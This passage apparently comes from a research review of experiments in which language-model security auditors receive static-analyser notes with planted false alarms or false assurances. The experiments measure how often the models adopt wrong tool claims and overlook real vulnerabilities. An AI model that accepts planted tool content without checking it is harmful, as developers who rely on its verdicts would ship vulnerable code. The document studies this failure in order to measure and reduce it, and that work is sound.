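
### Adoption and override rates

Verdicts on code are either "vulnerable" or "safe", but many tools return open-ended answers such as a name or a number. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested agents with three such tools: a web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They planted wrong content in the tools' output and calculated two rates:

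- adoption rate = the share of cases with planted content in which the agent uses it in its final answer
- override rate = the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool

A model counts as answering correctly without the tool if at least two of three separate attempts are right.

The adoption rate measures how often a tool's error reaches the user, but not whether the model should have caught the error. A model that looks up a recent event may have no other source, in which case following the search result is reasonable. The override rate is better evidence of over-reliance because it covers only questions that the model can usually answer itself. In the search tests, the average adoption rate was 68.0% and the average override rate was 56.4%.

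In the worked example, the verifier accepts 4 of the 20 false alarms, so its adoption rate is 20%. Without the report, it correctly cleared 14 of the 20 functions involved. Its override rate is 0 out of 14 if the four accepted alarms all concern functions it had flagged on its own, and 4 out of 14, or 29%, if they all concern functions it had cleared. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the verifier's verdict on each function with and without the report, not just the totals.

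Both rates are harder to interpret when there are only two possible answers. A model is unlikely to produce a planted false name by chance, but any mistake on a safe function matches a false alarm. A model that clears a function in two of three attempts might flag it on the fourth even if the alarm had no effect, and this would still count as an override. Vulnerability verdicts therefore need a comparison like the one with matched true notes, to show how often the model gives the same verdict without the tool's false claim.

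Nor does either rate measure what a model overlooks because the report omits it. For that, researchers need the recall on unflagged code.

### Coding answers for disputes

A model's written answer may show whether it challenged a claim, even when the verdict is "vulnerable" either way. Liu and Gao used a rule to search the answers for statements that a note is wrong, inaccurate, a false positive or inconsistent with the code.

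To test the rule, the researchers drew 80 answers to false notes, including 40 answers that the rule had marked as disputes. Two language models, Claude and DeepSeek's v4-pro, labelled each answer separately using the same written guide. The models recorded whether the answer checked at least one note against the code, whether it rejected a false note, and whether it based its verdict on a note taken at face value. The labelling sheet did not show which type of false note the researchers had planted or whether the verdict was correct.

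The researchers measured agreement between the two annotator models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for rejecting a false note and 0.75 for relying on a note. One researcher also labelled 20 of the answers and agreed with both models on every item.

By these labels, 97% to 100% of the disputes the rule marked were real, depending on the annotator, but it found only 70% to 76% of all disputes, so its counts are too low. For example, if the rule marks 30 of 100 answers, all correctly, and these are three quarters of the disputes, the true number of disputes is 40. The undercount matters less when comparing false alarms with false assurances, as long as the rule misses a similar share of the disputes in both cases.

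Of the three questions, the annotators agreed least on the one closest to verification, which was whether a model had checked a note against the code at all (kappa 0.52). When an answer mentions line 8 while discussing a note about line 8, the model may have checked the note or merely restated it, and it is often unclear from the text which it did. The validation also has gaps. DeepSeek's v4-pro was one of the models under study, and the 80 answers came from DeepSeek models. For qwen-plus, the researchers only read a sample of the marked answers, and they did not formally validate the rule for the seven models they added later.

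Whether an answer contains a planted fact is easier to judge. Yang and colleagues used a Qwen model to decide whether each final answer adopted the wrong content, and compared its judgments with the majority view of three people on 200 search answers. The model's judgments matched the majority's on 197 answers, with a kappa of 0.94. The model found 28 of the 31 adoptions the majority identified and flagged no others, so the adoption rates for search are probably slightly too low. Its judgments also matched the human labels on 94.4% of 126 answers based on another model's summaries.

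Disputing a claim also differs from verifying it. A model that confirms a true alarm by quoting the faulty line has verified the alarm without disputing it. A model can also dispute a claim without changing its verdict. In 35 answers, qwen-plus disputed a false alarm about a repaired function, but in 14 of them it still called the function vulnerable, perhaps because it had identified some other apparent defect.

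### Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

Even when a model correctly rejects a false claim, its reasoning may be wrong. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that removes an entry from a cache. A comment describes a helper function as removing the entry, and the model takes this to mean that the helper releases the entry's memory. The next line uses the entry, so the model reports a use-after-free, a defect in which a program uses memory it has already released.

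The function does contain a use-after-free, but in a different place. The helper only removes the entry from an index. A few lines later, the function itself releases the entry and then reads its name to write a log message. A test that scores only the verdict would mark the model correct, even though it relied on a misleading comment, much as it might rely on a false note in a report. A developer who followed the model's explanation would repair the wrong line. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an auditor's account of how a defect arises matters far more than its verdict, because an automated repair may depend on that account.

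To find such errors on a larger scale, Hu and colleagues had six models analyse functions from pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ code and write their reasoning as structured records. Each record lists the relevant variables and operations, how the memory state changes along each path, which safety rules the code breaks and the final verdict. A separate program compares the record with the code and looks for contradictions within the record. Most of its checks follow fixed rules, and language models handle the few that require interpretation.

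Errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones:

| Error in the record | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to a path that the record never declared | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the reasoning | 64% | 59% |

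This is less surprising if the models were often guessing. In a preliminary test by Hu and colleagues, four models were right about only 46% to 60% of functions, half of which were vulnerable. At that accuracy, many correct verdicts are luck, so there is little reason to expect better reasoning behind them than behind incorrect ones. A stronger auditor might show a larger difference. Some of the errors may also come from the format, because a model can take an operation into account without including it in the record. Still, the results show that a correct verdict from models like these is not evidence of a sound check.

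Asking another language model to judge the explanation may not help much. When the models' explanations were in ordinary prose, a judge that read the whole explanation found no error in 86.8% of the cases where the structured audit had found one. The judge read the prose and the audit used the record, so some errors may have appeared only in the record. The judge also had a harder task, because many of the errors were omissions and a missing step is hard to notice in fluent prose.

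Evidence of verification therefore has to include the reason as well as the verdict. In the payout function, a model that rejects the alarm about negative amounts because line 3 stops the function has checked the claim. It could also reject the alarm on the assumption that `transfer` refuses negative amounts, which nothing in the function supports. The rule for disputes would count both answers because the verdict is the same. A researcher could separate them by requiring the model to quote the line that decides each claim, then checking that the line exists and that the model's description of it is correct.

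## Which of the tool's false claims does a model catch?

In Liu and Gao's main experiment, language models caught more of an analyser's false alarms than its false assurances. When a note wrongly described a check as missing, most models looked for the check and found it. They were more likely to accept a note that wrongly described a check as present, and several missed real vulnerabilities as a result. This difference appeared in most of the eleven model configurations, but its size varied widely. Part of it may arise because false assurances are harder to disprove.

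### A missing check in a video library

One pair of functions comes from gpac, an open-source library for processing video. The function reads a number called `pps_id` from a video and uses it to select an entry in a table. The H.264 video standard, which a bug report at GNOME quotes, requires this number to lie between 0 and 255. In simplified form, with two of the original line numbers, the vulnerable version looks like this:

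```
      pps_id = read_number(video)
11    if pps_id is too large:
12        return -1
      entry = table[pps_id]
```

Line 11 rejects numbers that are too large but accepts negative ones, so a malicious file can make the function access memory outside the table. *CVE-2021-30022* (2021), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw of this kind in gpac, in which a negative `pps_id` passes the check and the program crashes. The fix makes line 11 reject negative numbers too.

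Liu and Gao's method gives four possible notes about the table access:

| Version of the function | Kind of note | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | True | `pps_id` is not too large, but nothing guarantees that it is not negative |
| Vulnerable | False assurance | Line 12 checks that `pps_id` is not negative |
| Repaired | True | `pps_id` is neither too large nor negative |
| Repaired | False alarm | Nothing guarantees that `pps_id` is not negative |

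A model can disprove the false alarm by reading line 11 of the repaired version, which contains the check. It can see that the false assurance cites the wrong line by reading line 12, which only exits the function. But to conclude that the function is vulnerable, it must also confirm that no other line performs the check.

### The functions and the instructions

The functions come from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ code from security repairs in 755 open-source projects. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced PrimeVul, labels functions cautiously because a repair often also changes harmless code. For example, it labels a function as vulnerable if a security repair changed only that function.

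For the main experiment, Liu and Gao chose 187 pairs with defects that an analyser can describe from a single function, such as accesses outside an array, missing null-pointer checks and divisions by zero. Neither version of a function could be longer than 150 lines. Their method produced false assurances for 83 of the vulnerable functions and false alarms for 97 of the repaired ones. Later tests used other parts of PrimeVul, which brought the study to 916 pairs and 16,572 audits.

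The prompt instructed the model to trace untrusted values through the function, state which checks guard each risky operation and finish with a verdict. When it included notes, it also said that the analysis was "exact for this function's code" and that it did not cover the function's callers or the functions it calls. A model that accepted a false note may therefore have been following its instructions. But this wording applied to both alarms and assurances, so it cannot by itself explain why models treated them differently.

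The two kinds of note differ in strength. The prompt defines an assurance as a note that a condition holds on every path to the operation, so a model that accepts a false assurance has no reason left to report that defect. An alarm means only that this function does not guarantee the condition. A model can accept a false alarm and still call the function safe by assuming that the calling code performs the check. Verdicts alone could therefore make models look more sceptical of alarms than they are, so it matters whether their written answers dispute the notes.

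### True notes add little

A full set of true notes raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's flash model by 0.02, both without reasoning (the version the study calls deepseek-chat) and with it. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Notes limited to the operations that the repair affected worked slightly better. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 0.06, about equally on vulnerable and repaired functions, but the gain was not statistically significant. With reasoning, the same notes raised accuracy on repaired functions by 0.13 and lowered it on vulnerable ones by 0.04. Without notes, the reasoning model had flagged 69% of all functions, and a note listing the relevant check seems to have made it less likely to flag the repaired ones.

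Liu and Gao conclude that relevant notes help by pointing the model to the right operation, not by adding information it could not get from the code. In an earlier test that supports this, they had deepseek-chat work through short Python programs and compared its statements with the programs' structure and behaviour. None of the 337 statements about structure was wrong. The few errors concerned values during a particular run, such as miscounted loop iterations. These programs were much simpler than the functions in PrimeVul, but in a small pilot with C and C++ code they also found that the model's statements about individual lines were almost always correct. In several cases, the model abandoned its own correct judgement in favour of a note.

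### False assurances and false alarms have opposite effects

The first four configurations gave these results, each compared with true notes about the same operations:

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions found, true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
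| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 0.97 → 0.83 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| qwen-plus | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.39 |

When false assurances replaced true notes, deepseek-chat missed about one in seven of the vulnerable functions it had found with the true notes (p = 0.012). If true notes raised detection by about 0.06 on these functions too, losing their correct alarm explains roughly half of the 0.11 drop in detection, and the false assurances explain the rest.

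The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger, but Liu and Gao tested this slower model on only 29 vulnerable functions with both kinds of notes. Four of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, which could be chance (p = 0.125). The other two configurations showed no loss. They found most vulnerable functions with either kind of note, but also flagged most of the repaired ones.

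The 83 functions are not typical of the whole set. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of them, compared with 45% of all 187 vulnerable functions without notes. The notes explain only a small part of this difference, so the test mostly covers defects that the model can often find. That suits a study of deference, because a false assurance can only make a model miss a defect it would otherwise have found. On subtler defects, false assurances could cause fewer extra misses because the model already misses more of those defects without them.

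No configuration became less accurate when given false alarms, and two became significantly more accurate. In the gpac example, a model would therefore be more likely to judge the repaired function safe when a note wrongly lists the check on line 11 as missing than when a note correctly lists it as present. Liu and Gao argue that the alarm directs the model to the flagged operation, where it finds the check and becomes more confident that the code is safe.

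A model may also clear a repaired function more often because catching one false alarm leads it to discount the other alarms in the same notes, though the study did not test this. The true notes about a repaired function can include accurate alarms that do not describe a real defect, such as one about a condition that only the calling code guarantees. Either way, the benefit depended on the model being able to find the check, which was always in the function it was reading.

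### What the models wrote about the notes

The models' written answers show a similar difference. The table gives the share of answers that disputed a note, according to the study's rule for finding disputes in the text:

| Configuration | Answers disputing a false alarm | Answers disputing a false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 80% | 28% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 49% | 14% |
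| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 26% | 7% |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% |

When the tool raised a false alarm, the DeepSeek models typically examined the operation, quoted the check and concluded that the note "appears to be a false positive". They more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on to other operations, even when the same model had carefully examined an alarm about similar code. In some answers, they wrote that the analyser's notes "confirm" the check.

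The gap of 52 percentage points for deepseek-chat is probably too large. The rule misses some disputes, and Liu and Gao's labelled sample suggests that it misses more when the false claim is an assurance than when it is an alarm, though they see no reason why it should. The two annotator models judged that 43% to 50% of the DeepSeek answers rejected a false assurance, while the rule found disputes in no more than 28% of answers for any of the three DeepSeek configurations. For false alarms, the annotators' estimate of 70% to 81% is close to the rule's figure for deepseek-chat. The rule may work better for alarms because models reject them in stock phrases such as "false positive". The annotators' estimates are rough because they rest on only 80 answers, but there is still a clear difference between the rejection rates, at about three in four for false alarms and one in two for false assurances.

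A model can also reach the right verdict without disputing a false assurance. When given false assurances, qwen-plus found 72 of the 83 vulnerable functions, but it disputed a note in only 35 of those 72 answers. In the other 37, it may have rejected the assurance without using words the rule detects, or flagged the function for a different reason. The second explanation probably accounts for many of these answers, because qwen-plus also flagged many repaired functions. Similarly, the reasoning version of DeepSeek's flash model rarely disputed false assurances but still found 90% of the vulnerable functions.

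### Seven more models

Liu and Gao devised their direction-aware measure after seeing results from these four configurations, so those results were not an independent test of it. Before running any other model, they predicted in writing that the asymmetry would be positive on average across seven new models, and fixed the data and the analysis script. They kept digital fingerprints of both documents but published them only after collecting the data, so outsiders have to take their word for the date.

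The seven models were three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.7, Moonshot's kimi-k2.6 and kimi-k3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, all run without reasoning. The prediction held, with a mean asymmetry of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry, and for five of them the confidence interval excluded zero.

False assurances significantly reduced the share of vulnerable functions that four of the models found:

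| Model | Drop in vulnerable functions found |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.19 |
| kimi-k3 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.7 flash | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.7 max | 0.13 |

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the seven models. Six of them disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. DeepSeek's v4.1-flash disputed 75% of false alarms and 39% of false assurances, and kimi-k3 disputed 61% and 24%.

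In the first four configurations, the mean asymmetry was 0.13, mostly because false alarms backfired, moving verdicts away from "vulnerable" by 0.10. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by only 0.03. In the seven new models, false assurances contributed more, moving verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The new models therefore provide stronger evidence that false assurances mislead models. The evidence that false alarms do little harm is similar in both groups.

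The replication used new models but the same 187 pairs of functions. If something about these functions or their false notes made the assurances unusually convincing, it would have affected all eleven configurations. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of functions, not how much the asymmetry might vary in models from other companies.

### Can a model disprove an assurance when asked?

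The models may have accepted false assurances because they did not check them or because they could not disprove them. To separate these explanations, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same functions and notes but asked it to judge each claim instead of the code. The model had to state whether the code confirmed the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled, and quote the deciding lines.

| Claim | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
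|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurances | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True alarms | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

The model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms. It did far better than in the audits, where the rule found a dispute in only 28% of its answers about false assurances. It could therefore have disproved many of the false assurances it accepted while auditing, but it did not check them.

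When it had to check both kinds of claim, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and only 2% of true ones. It refuted 79% of false alarms but also 45% of true ones, so much of its success with false alarms came from rejecting alarms in general. It therefore separated true claims from false ones better for assurances than for alarms, even though assurances misled it more easily during an audit.

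Some rejections of true alarms may not be mistakes. An alarm here means only that the function does not guarantee a condition, and a model may call the alarm wrong when the missing guarantee seems harmless. The analyser also recognises only certain forms of check, so it could raise an alarm about code that has a check in another form. Still, a model that rejects nearly half of an analyser's correct alarms could remove real defects from a report.

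Liu and Gao also made false assurances easier to refute by telling the model that a claim is false if, for example, "the cited line does not contain the claimed check". The invented assurances have this flaw. The model could refute the gpac assurance by noticing that line 12 is a return statement, without establishing that the check is missing from the whole function. A production analyser's wrong assurance is more likely to cite a real check that does not cover every case. In the payout function, for instance, it might cite the line that stores the outcome of the transfer, and the model would have to notice that the code never uses that outcome. The 76% may therefore overstate how well the model could refute a production tool's false assurances.

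### The remaining difference between functions

The results for false assurances and false alarms differ more when counted by function instead of by claim. Liu and Gao had 57 function pairs with both false assurances about the vulnerable version and false alarms about the repaired one. The model refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions (63%) and every false alarm for 48 of the repaired ones (84%). The difference is 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 37).

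The two ways of counting differ partly because the false alarms were of several kinds. For some, Liu and Gao restored an alarm that the repair had resolved. For others, they denied a real check on an operation that the repair affected. The model refuted 93% of the restored alarms and all of the denials about affected operations. When a function allowed neither kind, Liu and Gao denied a check on some other operation, and the model refuted only 70% of those denials. These must have made up more than half of the false alarms, because they lowered the overall figure to 79%. The false assurances all concerned operations that the repair affected, so their 76% should probably be compared with the 93% and 100%. On that comparison, deepseek-chat was less able to disprove false assurances than false alarms.

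Noticing that something is missing may be harder than noticing something that is there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On code changes from GitHub, the best model scored only 40% on a measure that combines completeness and correctness. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines instead, all three models tested scored at least 86% on code changes. The models date from 2025, and the task differs from auditing, where there is no original to compare with the code. The finding may also apply to auditing, though, because a repaired function contains a check that the model can find, whereas in a vulnerable one the model has to notice that the check is missing.

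Fu and colleagues also found that scores rose by about 36% on average when they marked each gap with a placeholder. A false assurance may likewise be easier to disprove when it cites a line, because the model then has one place to look.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. Asking the model to verify the tool's claims helped much more with assurances than with alarms, which suggests that it often doesn't verify assurances during an audit. But even when asked, it was worse at refuting every false assurance in a function than every false alarm, which suggests that assurances are also harder to refute. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributes, because refuting an alarm always meant finding a check in the code and refuting an assurance always meant showing that one was absent. It would help to test false assurances that a model can disprove by finding something in the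 code, such as a claim that a pointer is never released when a later line releases it. Liu and Gao also ran the ability test on only one model.

### Models that break the pattern

Two models did not check alarms more than assurances. On the original functions, qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and its verdict was correct in 35 of the 37 cases where it disputed a false assurance. However, its later results on new functions make it doubtful that checking assurances protects a model from being misled by false ones.

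The other exception, kimi-k2.6, disputed 58% of false assurances and 53% of false alarms, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts. But it cleared only 22% of the repaired functions when given true notes, and it gave no verdict in 24 of 369 answers. A team could not use it to find out whether a function is safe, so its resistance to false notes has little practical value.

### Smaller effects on new functions

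The asymmetry was stable across models, but the cost of false assurances was less stable across functions. Liu and Gao tested deepseek-chat on two further sets of functions and qwen-plus on one. The last set came from 300 pairs that they had not examined before, and they had written down in advance that false assurances would lower accuracy. The table shows how the share of vulnerable functions that each model found changed with false assurances, compared with true notes:

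| Functions | deepseek-chat | qwen-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Original set (83) | −0.11 (p = 0.012) | −0.01 (p = 1.0) |
| Second set (66) | −0.09 (p = 0.18) | Not tested |
| 300 unseen pairs (141) | −0.06 (p = 0.15) | −0.11 (p = 0.005) |
| All sets combined | −0.08 (p = 0.002) | −0.08 (p = 0.012) |

The results reversed on the unseen pairs. False assurances had originally misled deepseek-chat, but here it showed only a small drop, which could be chance. The model that had seemed immune lost 11 percentage points. The samples are small, so both reversals could be ordinary variation around a similar effect. The confidence interval for deepseek-chat on the unseen pairs runs from −0.14 to +0.01, which includes both its original estimate and zero.

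Combining the sets gives the same drop of 0.08 for both models. Liu and Gao chose this analysis only after seeing the separate results, and it includes the functions on which they first noticed the effect, which could inflate the estimate for deepseek-chat. A stricter calculation from their counts leaves those functions out. On the 207 functions in the second and third sets, deepseek-chat lost 30 correct verdicts and gained 15 when given false assurances, a drop of about 0.07 (exact test, p ≈ 0.04). The effect therefore does not depend on the original functions, although this calculation was also done after the results were known.

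The test on the 300 unseen pairs included no false alarms, so it can show whether false assurances still mislead these models on new code, but not whether the models still respond differently to false assurances and false alarms. The drops of up to 0.19 for the seven models in the replication could also shrink on other functions, as the first estimate for deepseek-chat did.

### Invented notes and functions without their callers

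Liu and Gao argue that their estimate of deference may be too low because they invented the false notes. A real analyser's wrong guarantees could be harder to disprove than an assurance that cites the wrong line. But the estimate could also be too high, because the invented notes were consistently wrong exactly where the defect was, while a real report might contain one wrong guarantee next to several correct alarms about the same operation. The experiment does not address how often production analysers issue false guarantees.

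A single function may also contain too little information to judge it reliably. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and found that none could be identified as vulnerable without information from outside the function. The missing information was often the values that other code might pass in. PrimeVul reduces this problem by favouring repairs that change only one function, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that understanding even a simple repair to one function may require knowing how the rest of the program uses that function.

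The gpac example shows how this could affect the scores. The repaired check rejects numbers above 255, so it allows 255. According to NVD, the table has only 255 entries, numbered 0 to 254 in C. If that description applies to the pair in the experiment, the "repaired" function could still reach one entry past the end. A model that flagged it for this reason would be right about the code but wrong according to PrimeVul's label. The model could not be sure, however, because the check does not include the table's size. Liu and Gao do not identify their pair with this database entry, so the example only illustrates how labels and missing context can distort a result.

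Such errors damage comparisons between notes less than they damage the accuracy figures, because the same function and label appear in both conditions. Missing context could still affect how much weight a model gives the notes, since it may follow a confident assurance when the code leaves the verdict uncertain. An agent that can open the calling code would have another source of evidence, but also more places to look for a check that does not exist.

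Only two of the eleven configurations used reasoning, both at a low setting. At the default setting, the models often used all 32,000 of their allowed tokens before reaching a verdict. False assurances did not reduce detection by the flash model with reasoning, but deepseek-v4-pro missed four more of its 29 functions when given them. The study therefore cannot show whether longer reasoning would make a model check assurances or only find better arguments for them.

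The auditor models came from four Chinese companies, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested models from all three on PrimeVul, but with a much vaguer claim. They told each model that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", with no reason or line number.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when they were labeled "VULNERABLE" than when they were labeled "SAFE", but it also flagged 32 points more of the harmless functions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increases were about 4 and 5 points. GPT 5.2 flagged about 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions and 11 points fewer of the harmless ones when the label was "VULNERABLE". For all three models, the label mostly changed how often the model flagged code, not how well it distinguished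 vulnerable functions from harmless ones.

A false alarm about `pps_id` gives a model an operation and a missing condition to check, while a bare label gives it nothing specific. This may be why specific false alarms often led Liu and Gao's models to judge code safe, whereas a "VULNERABLE" label made most of Shahriar and colleagues' models flag more code. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them can only suggest this explanation. The results do show that a tool's verdict can influence models from Anthropic and Google, but whether these models would check a false assurance about a particular line remains untested.

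## What happens to defects the report does not mention?

A model that reads the payout report may overlook the missing ownership check, which the report doesn't mention. To test whether a report causes such omissions, researchers need to measure the model's recall on defects the tool did not flag, with and without the report. If recall is lower with the report, the model is missing defects it would otherwise find.

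Even a small drop in the model's recall on unreported defects can matter, because the tools miss so many. In the study of Java projects, CodeQL found only 7 of 81 known vulnerabilities. A model that finds half of the 81 on its own would probably find three or four of those seven, so a report listing all seven could add only the other three or four. A drop of five percentage points in the model's recall on the remaining 74 would cancel that gain.

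Few studies have measured recall on unflagged defects, and the evidence conflicts.

### Why overall recall is not enough

A model's overall recall can rise while its recall on unflagged defects falls. Counts published by Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, show that Slither's report raised overall recall from 31% to 38% with the plain prompt. Suppose that Slither flagged half of the vulnerable examples. The plain-prompt result would then fit either of these outcomes, among others:

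| Defects found | Without the report | With the report, search unchanged | With the report, search reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 792 | 244 | 354 | 474 |
| Unflagged, of 792 | 244 | 244 | 124 |
| All, of 1,584 | 488 | 598 | 598 |

In the last column, the report halves the models' recall on unflagged defects, but the total is the same as in the previous column.

Results for each type of defect could help distinguish these outcomes. Slither's report cannot name a defect if Slither has no detector for its type, so a fall in recall on those types would suggest that the models had searched less. The comparison would have to pool many types, because the suite has only 88 vulnerable examples for 49 types. The study's overall totals do not separate the types that Slither can detect from the rest.

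Under the step-by-step prompt, 14 of the 18 configurations listed fewer findings when given the report. The total fell by 18%, excluding GPT Oss 120b, whose unreadable answers distort the count. This drop is only a weak hint, since the models may have searched less or discarded more weak findings.

### A checklist of the tool's points

Liu and Gao saw a clearer sign of reduced searching in a pilot. They asked deepseek-chat to audit 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without the analyser's notes and in 11 with them.

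The researchers then presented the notes as a checklist. For each risky operation, the model had to determine whether the code met the conditions that make the operation safe. With the checklist, the model called more functions safe, so the number of pairs it judged correctly fell to 5 or 6.

One explanation is that the model stopped auditing once it had gone through the report's list. In the payout example, it might settle the three points in the report and never check who is allowed to call the function. But the real defect may instead have been on the list, and the model may have considered it but wrongly judged the code safe. The count of correct pairs does not distinguish between these two errors.

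The pilot is also very small. Even if the checklist spoiled five pairs and improved none, an exact test would give p = 0.06.

In another variant, the researchers asked the model to reconsider its verdict in light of the tool's concerns. It then judged nine pairs correctly. It changed seven verdicts, five of them from a correct "safe" on a repaired function to a false alarm. Drawing attention to the tool's points pushed verdicts towards "safe" in one format and mostly towards "vulnerable" in the other. How the researchers presented the notes seems to have mattered at least as much as their content.

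### True notes about other operations

The main study tested this more directly. For 183 functions, Liu and Gao gave the models only true notes about operations away from the repair, each with an alarm attached. A model that examined only the operations the tool listed would miss the defect.

Compared with no notes, accuracy changed by 0.00 for deepseek-chat and by +0.01 for DeepSeek's flash model with reasoning. This lack of effect is somewhat surprising, because the prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's code, so a model could reasonably have inferred that an operation without a note was safe.

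This is the best evidence that models keep searching where a tool is silent, but it has several weaknesses:

- The two figures combine vulnerable and repaired functions. If the notes made a model miss more defects but also clear more repaired functions, the changes could cancel out.
- A verdict of "vulnerable" does not show which defect the model found. It could flag a function because of an irrelevant alarm, overlook the real defect and still score as correct.
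- The test could have missed a modest effect. For notes about the relevant operations, which covered a similar number of functions, the confidence interval for deepseek-chat was 0.13 wide.
- The functions were at most 150 lines long, so the model had all the code in front of it. In a large project, a report may also influence which files an agent opens, and a defect in an unopened file has no chance of being found.

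Liu and Gao's data could support a closer test. The analyser produced notes about the repaired operation for only 189 of the 374 functions in the main study. The other 185 are natural cases of a report that does not mention the known defect. For the vulnerable functions among them, researchers could compare audits without notes to audits with the full set of true notes, and count a defect as found only if the answer describes it.

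### Can a report free the model to look elsewhere?

A report could also improve the search for unflagged defects. Keltek, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Cybersecurity Vulnerability Scanning based on LLM-supported Static Application Security Testing*, argue that a model given the tool's findings can focus on other code and other kinds of defect. Their system, LSAST, gives a model the code and a list of findings from Bearer, an open-source static analyser. The list contains only the type and line numbers of each finding. They prompt the model to report only vulnerabilities that Bearer did not find and that are certain to be present.

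Keltek and colleagues measured how a report affects a model's detection of defects the report does not mention. They ran Meta's Llama-3-70B on code from four deliberately insecure web applications, built for training and for testing tools. One run used only the code, and another added Bearer's list of findings. A third also added descriptions of vulnerabilities in other software from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers to report flaws. The team discarded any finding that Bearer had also made and judged the rest by hand.

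These are the smallest counts that fit their published percentages:

| What the model received | Real defects found | Wrong findings | Real defects missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 12 | 7 | 31 | 28% |
| Code and Bearer's list | 31 | 5 | 14 | 69% |
| Code, Bearer's list and other vulnerability reports | 15 | 4 | 27 | 36% |

The reported recall for the first run is 18%, but the reported accuracy and F1 score both imply 28%. Either way, the model found far more unflagged defects with the report than without it, whereas errors of omission would have reduced the number it found. A smaller share of its findings were also wrong.

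The report itself may not have caused the improvement, because the task changed too. With Bearer's list, the model had to look for new defects, whereas without it the model could spend part of its answer on defects Bearer had found, which the scoring discarded. Asking the model for a second round of findings, without any report, might have helped as much. A fairer comparison would be to ask for every defect in both runs and score only the ones Bearer missed.

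The way the researchers counted missed defects also makes recall look too high. They counted a defect as missed only if another run had found it, so defects that all three runs missed are left out. The total number of real defects should be the same for every run, but it comes to 43, 45 and 42. The applications are also well known, and the model may have seen descriptions of their flaws during training. The researchers also tested LSAST on pyDust, a Python package used in industry, and it found several vulnerabilities that conventional scanners had missed, but they did not report what the model found there without Bearer's list.

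In the third run, the extra vulnerability reports halved the number of defects found. Keltek and colleagues think these reports distracted the model because many had little to do with the code. If so, extra security information can lead a model to miss defects even when it contains no false claims about the program.

Different instructions may explain why Liu and Gao's checklist and LSAST had such different results. The checklist listed what to examine, so the model may have treated the audit as complete once it had covered every item, whereas LSAST's prompt listed what the model could skip, which left it to look for other defects. This is only a possibility, because the experiments also used different models, programming languages and scoring methods. Researchers could test it by giving one model the same report with each instruction.

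### Hybrid auditors that report only totals

Studies of other systems that combine a model with an analyser report better overall results, but they do not show whether the gain came from defects the analyser flagged or from those it missed.

In *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing*, adding Slither's output to SmartAuditFlow raised the share of known defects it found from 37.2% to 39.9%. The test contracts came from professional audits and contained 784 defects of high or medium severity. The average number of findings per contract fell slightly, from 16.9 to 16.1, so the system did not find more defects simply by reporting more findings.

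The study does not separate the defects that Slither flagged from the rest. It reports that Slither and another analyser, Mythril, often found none of the subtler problems in these contracts. If Slither flagged very few of the known defects, recall on the others cannot have fallen far. Suppose Slither flagged 5% of them, and SmartAuditFlow alone found 37.2% of both flagged and unflagged defects. To reach 39.9% overall with Slither's report, the system must have found about 36.7% of the unflagged defects, even if it accepted every correct alarm. If Slither flagged 10%, that figure would be 33.2%, a more noticeable drop.

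This makes a large loss unlikely, but it doesn't show that the report improved the search elsewhere. The test used a single attempt per contract, so part of the 2.7-point gain could be chance. SmartAuditFlow's design may also protect it from errors of omission. The model receives Slither's output at the first stage, then plans the audit and works through separate tasks, such as checking access controls. These tasks can keep the model searching in places the report does not mention, but a model that receives the report in a single prompt does not have them.

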